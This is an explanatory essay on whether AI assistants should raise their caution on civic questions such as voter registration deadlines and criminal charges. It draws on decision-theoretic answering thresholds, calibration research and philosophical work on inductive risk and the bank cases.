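# Should an AI assistant be more cautious when a topic matters more to public life?

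## What caution means in an AI assistant, and what civic stakes are

AI assistants, also called chatbots, are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language. Some of their answers are wrong, often with nothing in the wording to show it. Caution means hedging, checking and citing sources, or declining to answer when an answer might be wrong. Developers, election groups and researchers disagree about whether an assistant should be more cautious when a question matters more to public life.

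The harm from a wrong answer can vary widely between questions, such as what year a film came out, whether prosecutors have charged a named person with a crime, and when voter registration closes.

### Careless and careful answers

If someone asks when the film *The Hurt Locker* came out, a careless answer is 2010, the year it won the Academy Award for best picture. A careful answer is that it premiered at the Venice film festival in 2008 and reached American cinemas in 2009. The difference would matter little to most people who ask.

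For the second question, suppose police arrested a local man on Tuesday and released him on Wednesday while they kept investigating. "Yes, he faces fraud charges" is careless because it confuses an arrest, which police make on suspicion, with a charge, the formal accusation that starts a criminal case. A careful answer might be, "The sheriff's office says deputies arrested him on Tuesday. I found no report of a charge as of this morning." The reader learns who made the claim, how recent the information is and what remains unconfirmed.

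Voter registration deadlines in the United States differ between states and can change with every election cycle, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT and Google's AI search handle voters' questions. A careless assistant asked for the deadline gives one date without asking where the user lives, or repeats the date from the last election. In a test reported by Fortune (2024), four of five chatbots wrongly said that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before Election Day. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, so a voter who believed the chatbot might have stayed home needlessly. A careful assistant asks for the state, gives the date for the coming election, says whether it differs for online, postal and in-person registration, and links to the state's election office.

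### The forms that caution takes

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Wording that signals doubt | "I think the film came out in 2008." |
| Attribution | Saying who makes a claim, instead of asserting it | "Police say he took the money." |
| Sourcing | Searching for evidence, choosing which sources to rely on and citing them | Reading the deadline on the state's election site and linking to the page |
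| Abstention | Not answering because the answer may be wrong | "I could not confirm whether prosecutors have charged him." |
| Refusal | Not answering because of a rule about the topic or the request, whatever the confidence | "I don't discuss criminal allegations against named people." |
| Redirect | Sending the user to another source, in place of or next to an answer | "Your state's election office lists the deadline." |

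Abstention and refusal can look identical to a user, but an assistant that abstained can answer once it finds better evidence, such as a court record, while one that refused will still refuse. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginia voter recalled that ChatGPT had once refused a political question, saying only "I can't help you with that." By September 2026, it would compare candidates on criteria he chose but still would not tell him how to vote.

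Hedging takes an assistant little effort and is easy to do badly. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six assistants on election questions for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They grouped hedging answers with incomplete ones, as answers that were right at the core but could still lead a voter to miss a deadline or lose a ballot. Yet they also want developers to make assistants express "appropriate uncertainty" about election rules that are conditional, recent or local. The two judgments are compatible because some hedges are more useful than others. "Rules may vary" gives the voter nothing to act on, whereas "Your state changed this deadline for 2026, so confirm it with your county" explains what is uncertain and how to check it.

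It is easier to count how often a model looks for sources than to judge how well it uses them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran more than 600 test prompts about the 2026 midterm elections and found that two of its models searched the web on 92% and 95% of them. Those rates are good evidence that the models looked things up, but weaker evidence that they picked the right page or read it correctly.

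### A calibrated assistant need not be a cautious one

Confidence is the probability an assistant gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If an assistant is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Calibration is valuable, but a calibrated assistant must still decide what to do when it is unsure. Suppose an assistant tells a hundred voters, "I am about 55% sure that your deadline is October 5." If the date is right for 55 of them, the assistant is perfectly calibrated on this question, even though 45 voters have the wrong date. A cautious assistant would treat 55% confidence as a reason to search first or hold back. To do this, it needs an answering threshold, the lowest confidence at which answering is better than abstaining. The right threshold depends on the error penalty (λ), which is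 the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one.

A higher threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions that the assistant answers. Suppose a calibrated assistant receives 1,000 questions about deadlines, and is 95% confident on 600 of them and 55% confident on the other 400. If it answers everything, it gives 790 right answers and 210 wrong ones. If it answers only when it is more than 90% confident, the wrong answers fall to 30. But coverage drops to 60%, and 220 of the 400 people it turns away would have received the correct date.

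An assistant can also be cautious in manner but badly calibrated. If it opens every reply with "I'm not certain, but" and is right 99% of the time, its users cannot tell which of its doubts to take seriously. Calibration does not require much knowledge. If 60% of arrests in a county lead to charges, an assistant could give everyone arrested there a 60% chance of being charged and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual cases.

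### Civic stakes and personal stakes

Civic stakes are what the public, and not only the person asking, gains from a right answer or loses from a wrong one. They differ from personal stakes such as health or money. If someone asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take, a bad answer mostly harms that person. A wrong answer about whether a neighbour faces charges hardly harms the person asking, but it harms the neighbour and leaves the community believing something false about a criminal case.

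The registration question has both personal and civic stakes, since the person asking may lose a vote and the public may lose a participant in the election. One lost vote rarely changes a result, but the civic stakes still matter because assistants tend to repeat their errors, and different assistants tend to make the same ones. De la Fuente and colleagues found that five of the six models answered one Arizona question with an out-of-date deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on a ballot. A popular assistant that relies on an outdated page can misinform everyone in the state who asks it, many more people than a clerk with the wrong date would.

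Civic stakes include gains as well as losses. An assistant that stays silent misses the chance to help someone vote by telling them about same-day registration, or to repair a reputation by correctly reporting that prosecutors dropped a case.

People may see civic questions as a separate and especially serious category. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 American citizens, 73% opposed letting AI recommend how people should vote, while 59% opposed letting it give definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans and 34% opposed letting it give investment advice. These answers concern advice, though, and someone who wants no advice on how to vote may still want a plain answer about where their polling place is.

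### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Fewer use them for news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in an August 2026 Pew survey, 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. About 65% never did, and only 1% preferred to get their news this way.

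Use for elections is even lower. In October 2026, weeks before the midterms, 8% of adults told Pew they were using chatbots for information about those elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of this group, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted to know about registration, polling places or voting by mail, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news summary of the survey. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, which is still several million people, though the breakdown is based on 427 respondents.

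Estimates vary considerably with the wording of the question. When Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked about politics in general, 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves, which leaves a far larger group who do so at least occasionally. People also see AI answers when they use search engines. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of adults see these summaries at least sometimes. In a May 2026 poll of registered voters, described in the newsletter caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 62% expected to use Google Search. Many voters will therefore read AI answers they did not seek out.

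The pattern is similar outside the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the countries it covers. Weekly use reached 17% in the youngest age group, and 1% of respondents called AI their main source. Press Gazette, reporting on the same research, notes no rise in Britain or the United States, which fits poorly with Pew's American figures. Some of the gap may arise because the Reuters Institute counts weekly use, while Pew counts people who get news this way "at least sometimes".

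### Where an assistant's habits come from

An assistant's behaviour has several layers, and a developer can adjust caution in most of them. The first is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. From this it learns facts and the tone in which people state them. The text ends at some date, so the model can give a 2024 deadline when asked about 2026.

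The next stage is feedback training, in which people or other models rate sample answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind that score well. This trains the raters' preferences into the model, including their opinion of hedging.

Developers also write down the behaviour they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and conduct, and the company uses it in training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a counterpart, the Model Spec, which it describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

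A system prompt, by contrast, is a set of instructions that the company running an app places before each conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model. It is much shorter than the constitution, which Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts at more than ten times the length of the published prompt for one Claude model. System prompts also complicate testing. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through programming interfaces, which may lack the consumer apps' prompts and election safeguards, so voters could see different answers from those in the study.

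Finally, search tools let an assistant fetch pages when a user asks a question. A company can also connect the assistant to a source it chooses. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a link to Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles registration rules and deadlines with state and local officials.

### The main positions

Suppose one local news site reports that prosecutors have charged the arrested man, and no other source confirms it. What should an assistant do with that report?

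Some people think an assistant should use more caution of every kind as the stakes rise. They would let it guess the year a film came out, but if someone's reputation were at stake, they would want it to hedge heavily or decline to answer until there was a second source. Google does something similar with its AI search summaries, which the Reuters Institute notes it switches off for some queries about breaking news.

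Others want caution to be uniform, because honesty does not depend on the topic. They think the assistant should report the charge with as much doubt as an equally shaky claim about a film. The passages of Claude's constitution quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* support this view. They treat calibration as part of honesty and give a general reason, which is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them about the world.

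A third camp thinks higher stakes call for more checking but no other added caution. When the stakes are high, the assistant would check the court's records before replying, then base its wording only on the evidence. OpenAI's feed of official deadlines and Anthropic's frequent searches fit this view, but they also fit the view that every form of caution should increase.

Others think important topics call for fuller answers rather than more guarded ones. They want the assistant to give the report, name its source, explain how a charge differs from a conviction and say where to look up the case. States United makes a similar argument about voting. It found answers on registration that were correct but didn't mention the official site where the voter could register.

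## How the cost of an error sets the bar for answering

An assistant that is 80% sure of an answer can give it, stay silent or look for better evidence first. The standard way to compare these options in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, is to assign a value to each outcome, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Comparing answering with silence this way gives the answering threshold, the level of confidence above which answering is the better choice. The same method shows when to look for more evidence first, but the stakes affect that decision differently.

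### Deriving the threshold

Let a right answer be worth b and let a wrong one cost c. Both figures count everyone the answer affects, so civic stakes enter the sum here. Silence is worth 0 for now. If the assistant's confidence is p, it gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p:

expected value of answering = pb − (1 − p)c

Answering is at least as good as silence when this value is zero or more. Collecting the terms in p gives p(b + c) ≥ c, so the assistant should answer when

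p ≥ c / (b + c)

Dividing the top and bottom by b leaves only the error penalty, λ = c/b:

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the threshold in this form in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, where a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. They use it to test whether models respond to stated penalties, and find that the models mostly do not.

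| Error penalty λ | Answering threshold | Right answers needed to offset one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 |
| 100 | 99% | 100 |

C. K. Chow set out this rule long before today's chatbots, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, the field that builds programs to sort inputs such as images into classes. Under Chow's reject rule, a program finds the most probable class for an input and declines to classify the input if that class's probability is below a threshold. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto explain in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow proved this rule gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections, provided that the program knows the probabilities exactly.

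Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) traces one version of it to Pauker and Kassirer. In that version, c is the harm of treating someone who is not ill and b is the benefit of treating someone who is.

Different scoring schemes can produce the same threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, drop the penalty for wrong answers and award points for abstaining, because they think people find that easier to understand. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and a right answer earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*,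 award fewer points for both abstaining and answering correctly.

| Scheme, at a 75% threshold | Right | Wrong | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Kalai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

Subtracting 0.75 from every score in the Kalai scheme gives the Terven scheme, and multiplying those scores by four gives the Wang scheme. Neither step changes which option is better. In ordinary accuracy scoring, λ is 0, so the threshold is also 0 and a model should always guess.

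### Three questions, three thresholds

The values below are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Question | b | c | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the film come out? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Have prosecutors charged this man? | 5 | 45 | 9 | 90% |
| When does voter registration close? | 10 | 30 | 3 | 75% |

A right answer about the charge helps the person asking a little, but a wrong one could make the man lose his job or his standing in the town. A right answer about the registration deadline does more good, because it may enable someone to vote. An assistant that is 80% confident in each answer should therefore give the film's year (expected value 0.6) and the deadline (2), but not say that the man faces charges (−5).

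Both civic questions matter far more than the film question, and they matter roughly equally if importance is the sum of b and c. Yet the thresholds for the two civic questions are 15 points apart. An assistant that raised its bar based only on a topic's importance would treat them alike, and would either say too much about the arrested man or withhold too many correct deadlines.

### Why higher stakes alone do not raise the bar

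Suppose the next election is ten times as important as the last one, so that a right deadline does 100 units of good and a wrong one does 300 units of harm. The threshold is 300/400, which is still 75%, because multiplying b and c by the same number doesn't change the fraction. The threshold also stays the same when ten times as many people ask, as long as each right answer does as much good as before and each wrong answer as much harm.

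The threshold rises only if the harm grows faster than the benefit. That can happen in elections, because thousands of voters acting on the same wrong date could change a close result, and the public then loses more than the sum of the individual votes. If this raises c from 30 to 90 while b stays at 10, the threshold for the deadline becomes 90%, the same as for the criminal charge.

So anyone who wants an assistant to hold back more often on civic questions has to show that errors there do harm out of proportion to the good that right answers do. The importance of elections is not enough to show this. The case is easy to make for a criminal accusation, but harder for a polling place or a registration deadline, where an error is harmful for largely the same reasons that a right answer is useful.

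### What a check is worth

Higher stakes do change the case for looking things up. Decision analysts speak of the value of information, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes as the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before choosing. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who credit the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966), apply it to assistants that can ask the user a question before acting:

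value of a question = expected value after asking − value of acting now

The assistant should ask only if this exceeds the cost of asking. A web search fits the same formula.

Suppose a search uses 1 unit of time and computing and raises the assistant's confidence from 80% to 95%. Confidence rises partly because the search may let the assistant replace a wrong answer with a right one.

| Question | Value now, at 80% | Value after the search, at 95% | Gain | Gain minus cost |
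|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Criminal charge | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Registration deadline | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The value for the criminal charge is now 0 because staying silent is better than answering at 80%. Only the film question is worth answering from memory. For the others, the assistant should search.

If the stakes scale b and c by some factor, the gain from a search scales by the same factor, but the effort of searching stays the same. Take a version of the charge question with a tenth of the stakes, where b is 0.5 and c is 4.5. The threshold is still 90%, but a search now gains only 0.25, which is less than the effort it takes, so the assistant should neither search nor answer. At the original stakes it should search and then answer, so raising the stakes here leads to more checking and less silence.

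Abstaining can still be the better choice after a search. A search that ends at 95% on average might end at 99% nine times in ten and at 59% the other time, when the sources conflict or the court's site is down. The option to abstain makes such a search more valuable, because an assistant that answers the charge question only when the search goes well gets an average value of 4.05, compared with 2.5 if every search ended at exactly 95%.

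An assistant can also be sure enough to skip the search. If a search would bring it to 95% from any starting point, checking the criminal charge is worthwhile when its confidence is below 93%, and checking the deadline is worthwhile below 92.5%. Checking the film is never worthwhile, because even a 95% answer about it is worth less than the search. Medical testing has a similar upper limit, and also a lower one, because a positive result may not justify treating someone who was very unlikely to be ill. De Rooij and colleagues report a calculation for stable outpatients with HIV and possible tuberculosis of the lungs, based on decisions that clinicians in South Africa made about hypothetical patients. The treatment threshold was 74.5%, and a test could usefully change the decision if the probability of disease was between 6.2% and 96%.

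Dong and colleagues tested their formula in a version of the game 20 Questions. In one half, a model had to guess which of 100 animals the other player had in mind, with a correct guess worth 1. In the other, it had to pick one of 15 diseases from a patient's messages, with a correct diagnosis worth 10. The model listed the possible answers with probabilities, imagined the replies to each question it might ask, and estimated how much those replies would improve its final choice. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, this method scored 14.14. The best alternative, which kept asking until the model's confidence reached 90%, scored 11.49. This supports the view that a fixed confidence bar is a poor guide to when to stop checking. But Dong and colleagues set the values of 1 and 10 themselves, and nobody supplies such values to an assistant in ordinary use.

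### When the cost of checking grows with the stakes

The argument so far assumes that a search costs the same whatever the question. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, make a different assumption. In their question-answering task a wrong answer earns nothing, and retrieving a document shrinks the reward for a right answer by a fixed proportion. If the reward keeps a fraction γ of its value, the model should retrieve when

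γ × (chance of being right after retrieving) ≥ chance of being right now

With the figures used above, γ must be at least 0.84, so a search is worthwhile if it reduces the answer's value by no more than about 16%. Multiplying the reward by ten multiplies both sides of the comparison by ten, so the stakes cancel out here as well, and a more important question no longer justifies more checking.

Searching before answering usually takes a few seconds and a little computing power, whatever the subject. The delay can do more harm when the answer matters more, as it would for someone asking about registration from their phone ten minutes before the office closes. But for most civic questions, it seems more realistic to assume that the downside of searching is fixed than that it grows with the importance of the answer.

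When many people ask the same question, the cost of checking per answer can be lower still. If one verified date serves a thousand voters, a check that costs 1 adds only 0.001 to the cost of each answer. This is the economic case for arrangements like OpenAI's link to Democracy Works. The case is weaker for a local arrest, because few people will ask about it and the reported facts may change by the afternoon.

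### When silence has a cost

Silence is rarely free. A voter who gets no answer may give up, or may ask a friend who remembers the rules from four years ago. If not answering costs r, the assistant should answer when pb − (1 − p)c ≥ −r, which gives

p ≥ (c − r) / (b + c)

Suppose r is 4 for the registration deadline. The threshold then falls from 75% to 26/40, or 65%. If silence did as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold would be zero and the assistant should always give its best guess.

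Chow's rule already covers this. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the underlying ratio as the cost of rejecting minus the cost of being right, divided by the cost of being wrong minus the cost of being right. Since being right has a cost of −b, the ratio is (r + b)/(c + b). This is the largest chance of error worth accepting. For the deadline, it is 14/40, or 35%, which is equivalent to the 65% threshold.

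r depends on what the assistant offers in place of an answer. A bare "I don't know" gives the voter nothing, but a link to the state's election office may be nearly as useful as the date. If the link is worth 5, r becomes −5 and the threshold for stating a date rises to 87.5%. The assistant should therefore be more reluctant to answer from memory when it can offer a better redirect.

When silence does harm, the assistant also has more reason to check if it would otherwise say nothing. If the harm from silence about the criminal charge were 4, perhaps because the town would go on believing a false rumour, the gain from a search would rise from 2.5 to 6.5.

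### Where the rule falls short

The rule works only if the assistant's confidence is close to its real accuracy. Suppose it reports 95% confidence but is right 85% of the time. On the film question, its answers still have an average value of 0.7. On the criminal charge, its reported confidence exceeds the 90% threshold, so it answers and loses an average of 2.5 per answer. Overconfidence of this size does the most damage when the threshold is high, because the margin for error is small.

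Fumera and colleagues showed that when the probabilities contain errors, a single threshold may no longer give the best trade-off, whatever its level. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, and this beat Chow's rule at classifying sugar beets, potatoes and other land types in optical and radar images of English farmland. An assistant might likewise need a higher bar for crime than for films because it is more overconfident about crime, even if errors on the two topics did equal harm.

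Developers can correct a model's confidence scores, at least on familiar material. Ding and colleagues asked a model how sure it was of its answers to a set of factual questions, then adjusted its replies using questions with known answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 62 percentage points to 3. Such corrections do not always carry over to other questions. A filter that Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated on trivia questions worked well there, but on another question set it scored worse than a system that never answered. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, also moved a calibrated filter from one question set to another. At a 75% threshold, it did worse than telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". A developer who calibrates an assistant on trivia therefore cannot assume that its confidence is equally sound on civic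 questions, such as those about arrests and deadlines.

People must also agree on b, c and r, but even experts with a shared goal may disagree. According to de Rooij and colleagues, the calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis is 2–3%, yet most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. In terms of λ, the physicians give needless treatment 8 to 49 times as much weight, relative to the benefit of treating a real case, as the calculations do. One explanation is that they mind harm they cause more than harm they fail to prevent. Developers may have the same bias, since a false accusation can make headlines, while a voter giving up after an unhelpful reply will not. Whoever sets the values for an assistant also has less data than these physicians, who can use death rates.

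Finally, the rule treats an answer as simply right or wrong, but Guan and colleagues point out that different kinds of error usually have different costs. Wrongly saying that prosecutors have charged a man is worse than wrongly saying that they have not. If the second mistake costs 5 instead of 45, the threshold for saying that they have not charged him is 50%, so the bar depends on the answer as well as the question. Similarly, a voter told that registration closes two days earlier than it does will probably register early, but one told that it closes two days later may be unable to vote.

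Kalai and colleagues call their division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining "deliberately simple", and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess" as well. Attributed claims are just as hard to classify. "One local news site reports that prosecutors have charged him" can be true even if he faces no charge, and the rule includes no value for such an answer.

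## Whether stakes should change what is asserted or only how it is checked

High stakes are a good reason to check a claim before stating it. Philosophers disagree about whether they also raise the amount of evidence that the claim needs. The disagreement matters when an assistant has checked all it can and is still only 80% sure both of a film's release year and that prosecutors have charged a man. It could word both answers alike, or state the year and withhold the charge. The threshold formula favours withholding the charge, but applying it means assuming that the assistant, rather than the user, should weigh the harm.

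### Who should weigh the harm

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing the stakes, because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, a scientist needs more confidence to declare that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to declare that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

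Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give it to a child, and a vet whether to give it to a pet monkey. The scientist's confidence might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a single verdict on the batch can't suit both. If the scientist applied the child's standard to both, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let them decide, or make a separate decision for each of them.

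An assistant that gave everyone the same probability would treat all topics alike. It would say "80%" about the film, the criminal charge and the registration deadline, and each user would judge whether that was enough. It would also have little reason to abstain, since somebody might find even a 55% estimate useful.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and so must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view, and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that science doesn't much resemble his account of it, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations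 as laws, without giving them probabilities.

For AI assistants, I think Rudner is at least half right. A model can produce a confidence figure without anyone judging it reliable. But a developer who shows such figures to users has to decide they are reliable enough, and could reasonably tolerate a larger calibration error for claims about films than for claims about criminal charges.

### Choices that come before the probability

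Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, thinks Jeffrey's reply also applies too late in the research process. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, she argues that scientists risk error when they choose methods, record data and interpret results, before they have a hypothesis to accept or a probability to report.

Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Researchers exposed rats to it for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Labelling a borderline slide "cancer" risks making dioxin look too dangerous, which could lead to needless regulation, while labelling it "healthy" risks making dioxin look too safe, which could lead to too little. These choices are already part of the data when anyone calculates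 the probability that dioxin causes cancer.

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, gives two reasons why scientists who try to carry their doubts about each slide through to the final figure often fail. Sometimes nobody knows how large the doubt is. Studies of disease, for instance, often take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and the error rates are not well known. Even when scientists can estimate the doubt, they still have to decide whether the estimate is good enough, which is Rudner's point again.

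An assistant makes similar choices when it reads its sources. A jail's website might list "fraud" beside the arrested man's name, with no indication of whether this is the reason for his arrest or a charge that prosecutors have filed. The assistant may report 90% confidence that he faces a charge if it reads the entry as one, but only 40% if it reads it as the reason for the arrest. Even if the assistant gives the same kind of number on every topic, it still has to decide how to read the entry. This is a good reason to take more care over ambiguous evidence when a mistake would hurt someone.

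Douglas also argues that values can affect how much evidence a claim needs but can't replace evidence. An assistant that found a court record of the charge could not call the evidence weak just because the news would embarrass him. It might have a reason to say less, but not to misreport what it found.

She adds a point about statistical tests that favours checking over silence. Making a test stricter reduces false alarms but misses more real effects, and the only way to reduce both is to use a better test. Raising an assistant's threshold for answering is like making the test stricter, and having it check the court's records is like using a better test.

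### Users who want an answer, not a number

Jeffrey's proposal suits a doctor who knows what the vaccine is for and how much harm a mistake would do. It is less suited to a voter, who must decide what to do about the other 20% if told there is an 80% chance that registration closes on October 5. Most people in this position just want the date, and perhaps a warning if it is uncertain.

Once the assistant answers in words, it needs a cut-off between "October 5" and "probably October 5", so it faces Rudner's question again. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they must report their results. An adviser who must choose between "likely" and "very likely" will often have a probability near the border. The adviser must then risk sounding either too sure or not sure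 enough, and which is worse depends on what people will do with the advice.

A developer could use the same cut-offs for every topic, so that "probably" always meant, say, a 70–90% chance. This would still involve value judgements, but it would keep much of what is attractive in Jeffrey's view. Users who had learned from everyday questions how often "probably" turns out right could rely on the word when they asked about an election. If the assistant used "probably" for 80% on films and 97% on elections, they would have to relearn its meaning for each subject.

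A harder problem for Jeffrey is that the person who receives the probability may not be the one harmed by an error. Leaving the decision to the user is therefore much easier to defend for the deadline, where the voter bears much of the harm from a mistake, than for the charge, where the neighbour does.

Jeffrey's other option, a separate decision for each person, may be more realistic for an assistant than it was for his scientists. Scientists who publish a result cannot foresee everyone who will use it, but an assistant talks to one person at a time and can ask what the answer is for. Whether the registration deadline is October 5 or October 7 hardly matters to a voter who plans to register this afternoon, but it matters a great deal to one who plans to wait until the last day. Most users won't volunteer their plans, though, and an assistant that always asked would soon become tiresome.

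### The bank cases

Rudner and Jeffrey disagreed about what scientists should do with uncertain evidence. Some more recent philosophers go further and argue that stakes can affect whether a person knows something. If they are right, and if people should state as fact only what they know, then equally strong evidence could justify an unqualified answer about a film but not about a crime.

The standard examples are the bank cases, which Keith DeRose introduced in 1992 and Jason Stanley later adapted. A couple drive to the bank on a Friday to deposit a cheque and find long queues. One of them remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday and suggests coming back the next day. In the low-stakes version, little depends on when they deposit the money, while in the high-stakes version they will be in serious trouble if it isn't in the account by Monday. Many philosophers feel that "I know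 the bank will be open" is true in the low-stakes version and false in the high-stakes one, although the evidence is the same.

DeRose explains this by contextualism, the view that the standard for "knowing" varies with the conversation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* compares "know" to an indexical, a word such as "here" whose meaning depends on where someone uses it. Stanley instead thinks that "know" keeps the same meaning, but that whether people know something depends partly on what is at stake for them. This is a form of pragmatic encroachment, the thesis that practical matters help determine what a person knows. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend it by arguing that if you know something, you are justified in acting on it. The couple with the urgent cheque would be foolish to drive home just because they remember the bank being open one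 Saturday, so on this view they don't know that it will be open.

This kind of argument can work even when the stakes are low. *Interests*, a chapter defending a version of the thesis, describes Anisa, who reads in a history book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. She then plays a game in which she can win money by betting on that date, but doing so would be irrational. The chapter concludes that she knew the date while reading but no longer knows it while playing.

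In *Knowledge Ascriptions and the Psychological Consequences of Changing Stakes*, Nagel proposes that stakes affect people's need for closure, which is their desire to settle a question and stop thinking about it. Someone with a lot to lose may keep looking for evidence and have no settled belief yet, while someone with little to lose makes up their mind quickly. The two people differ in what they believe, so the cases don't show that stakes affect knowledge directly.

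These theories have different implications for an assistant because they differ on whose stakes matter. A literal reading of Stanley suggests that only the assistant's own stakes matter. If so, an assistant needs the same evidence for a claim about the film as for one about the criminal charge, since it has no cheque to deposit. Under contextualism, the user's stakes can matter because the user is part of the conversation. But neither theory automatically includes the stakes of the arrested man, who may not know the conversation is happening.

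### What ordinary speakers say

Philosophers who rely on the bank cases usually assume that ordinary people share their reactions. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* with 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries. Each participant read a low-stakes or high-stakes version of the story, in which Bob says that he knows the bank will be open, and then judged whether his statement was true. Among the 3,530 participants who correctly understood how important the deposit was, 85% of the low-stakes group and 82% of the high-stakes group said it was true.

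Some participants might simply have been taking Bob's point of view, so the researchers also had them choose between "Bob knows" and "Bob thinks he knows, but he doesn't actually know". This time 63% chose "knows" when the stakes were low and 58% when they were high. Both differences were statistically significant but very small, whereas the philosophers had predicted a switch from knowledge to ignorance.

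In *Much at stake in knowledge*, Dinges and Zakkou (2021) found a much larger effect with a different design. Their participants imagined saying "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" themselves and then receiving a phone call. Some got a call about dinner, some learned that missing the deposit would be a disaster, and some learned that another branch had stopped opening on Saturdays. They then said whether they stood by their claim. In *The Stakes Effect*, Shurakov (2025) repeated the experiment and tried two variations.

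| Share who did not stand by the claim | Call about dinner | High stakes | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and Zakkou | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| Shurakov, same design | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Shurakov, claim that a colleague knows | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Shurakov, only people who had chosen to say "I know" | 6% | 43% | 95% |

The effect is clearly repeatable, but its meaning is less clear. Shurakov concedes that not standing by a claim may differ from taking it back. A driver who has just heard that a closed bank would be a disaster may answer "I don't" to mean "I'd rather not rely on that", without thinking the earlier claim was false. The call also draws attention to the chance that the bank will be closed, although Dinges and Zakkou found that this explained only part of the effect.

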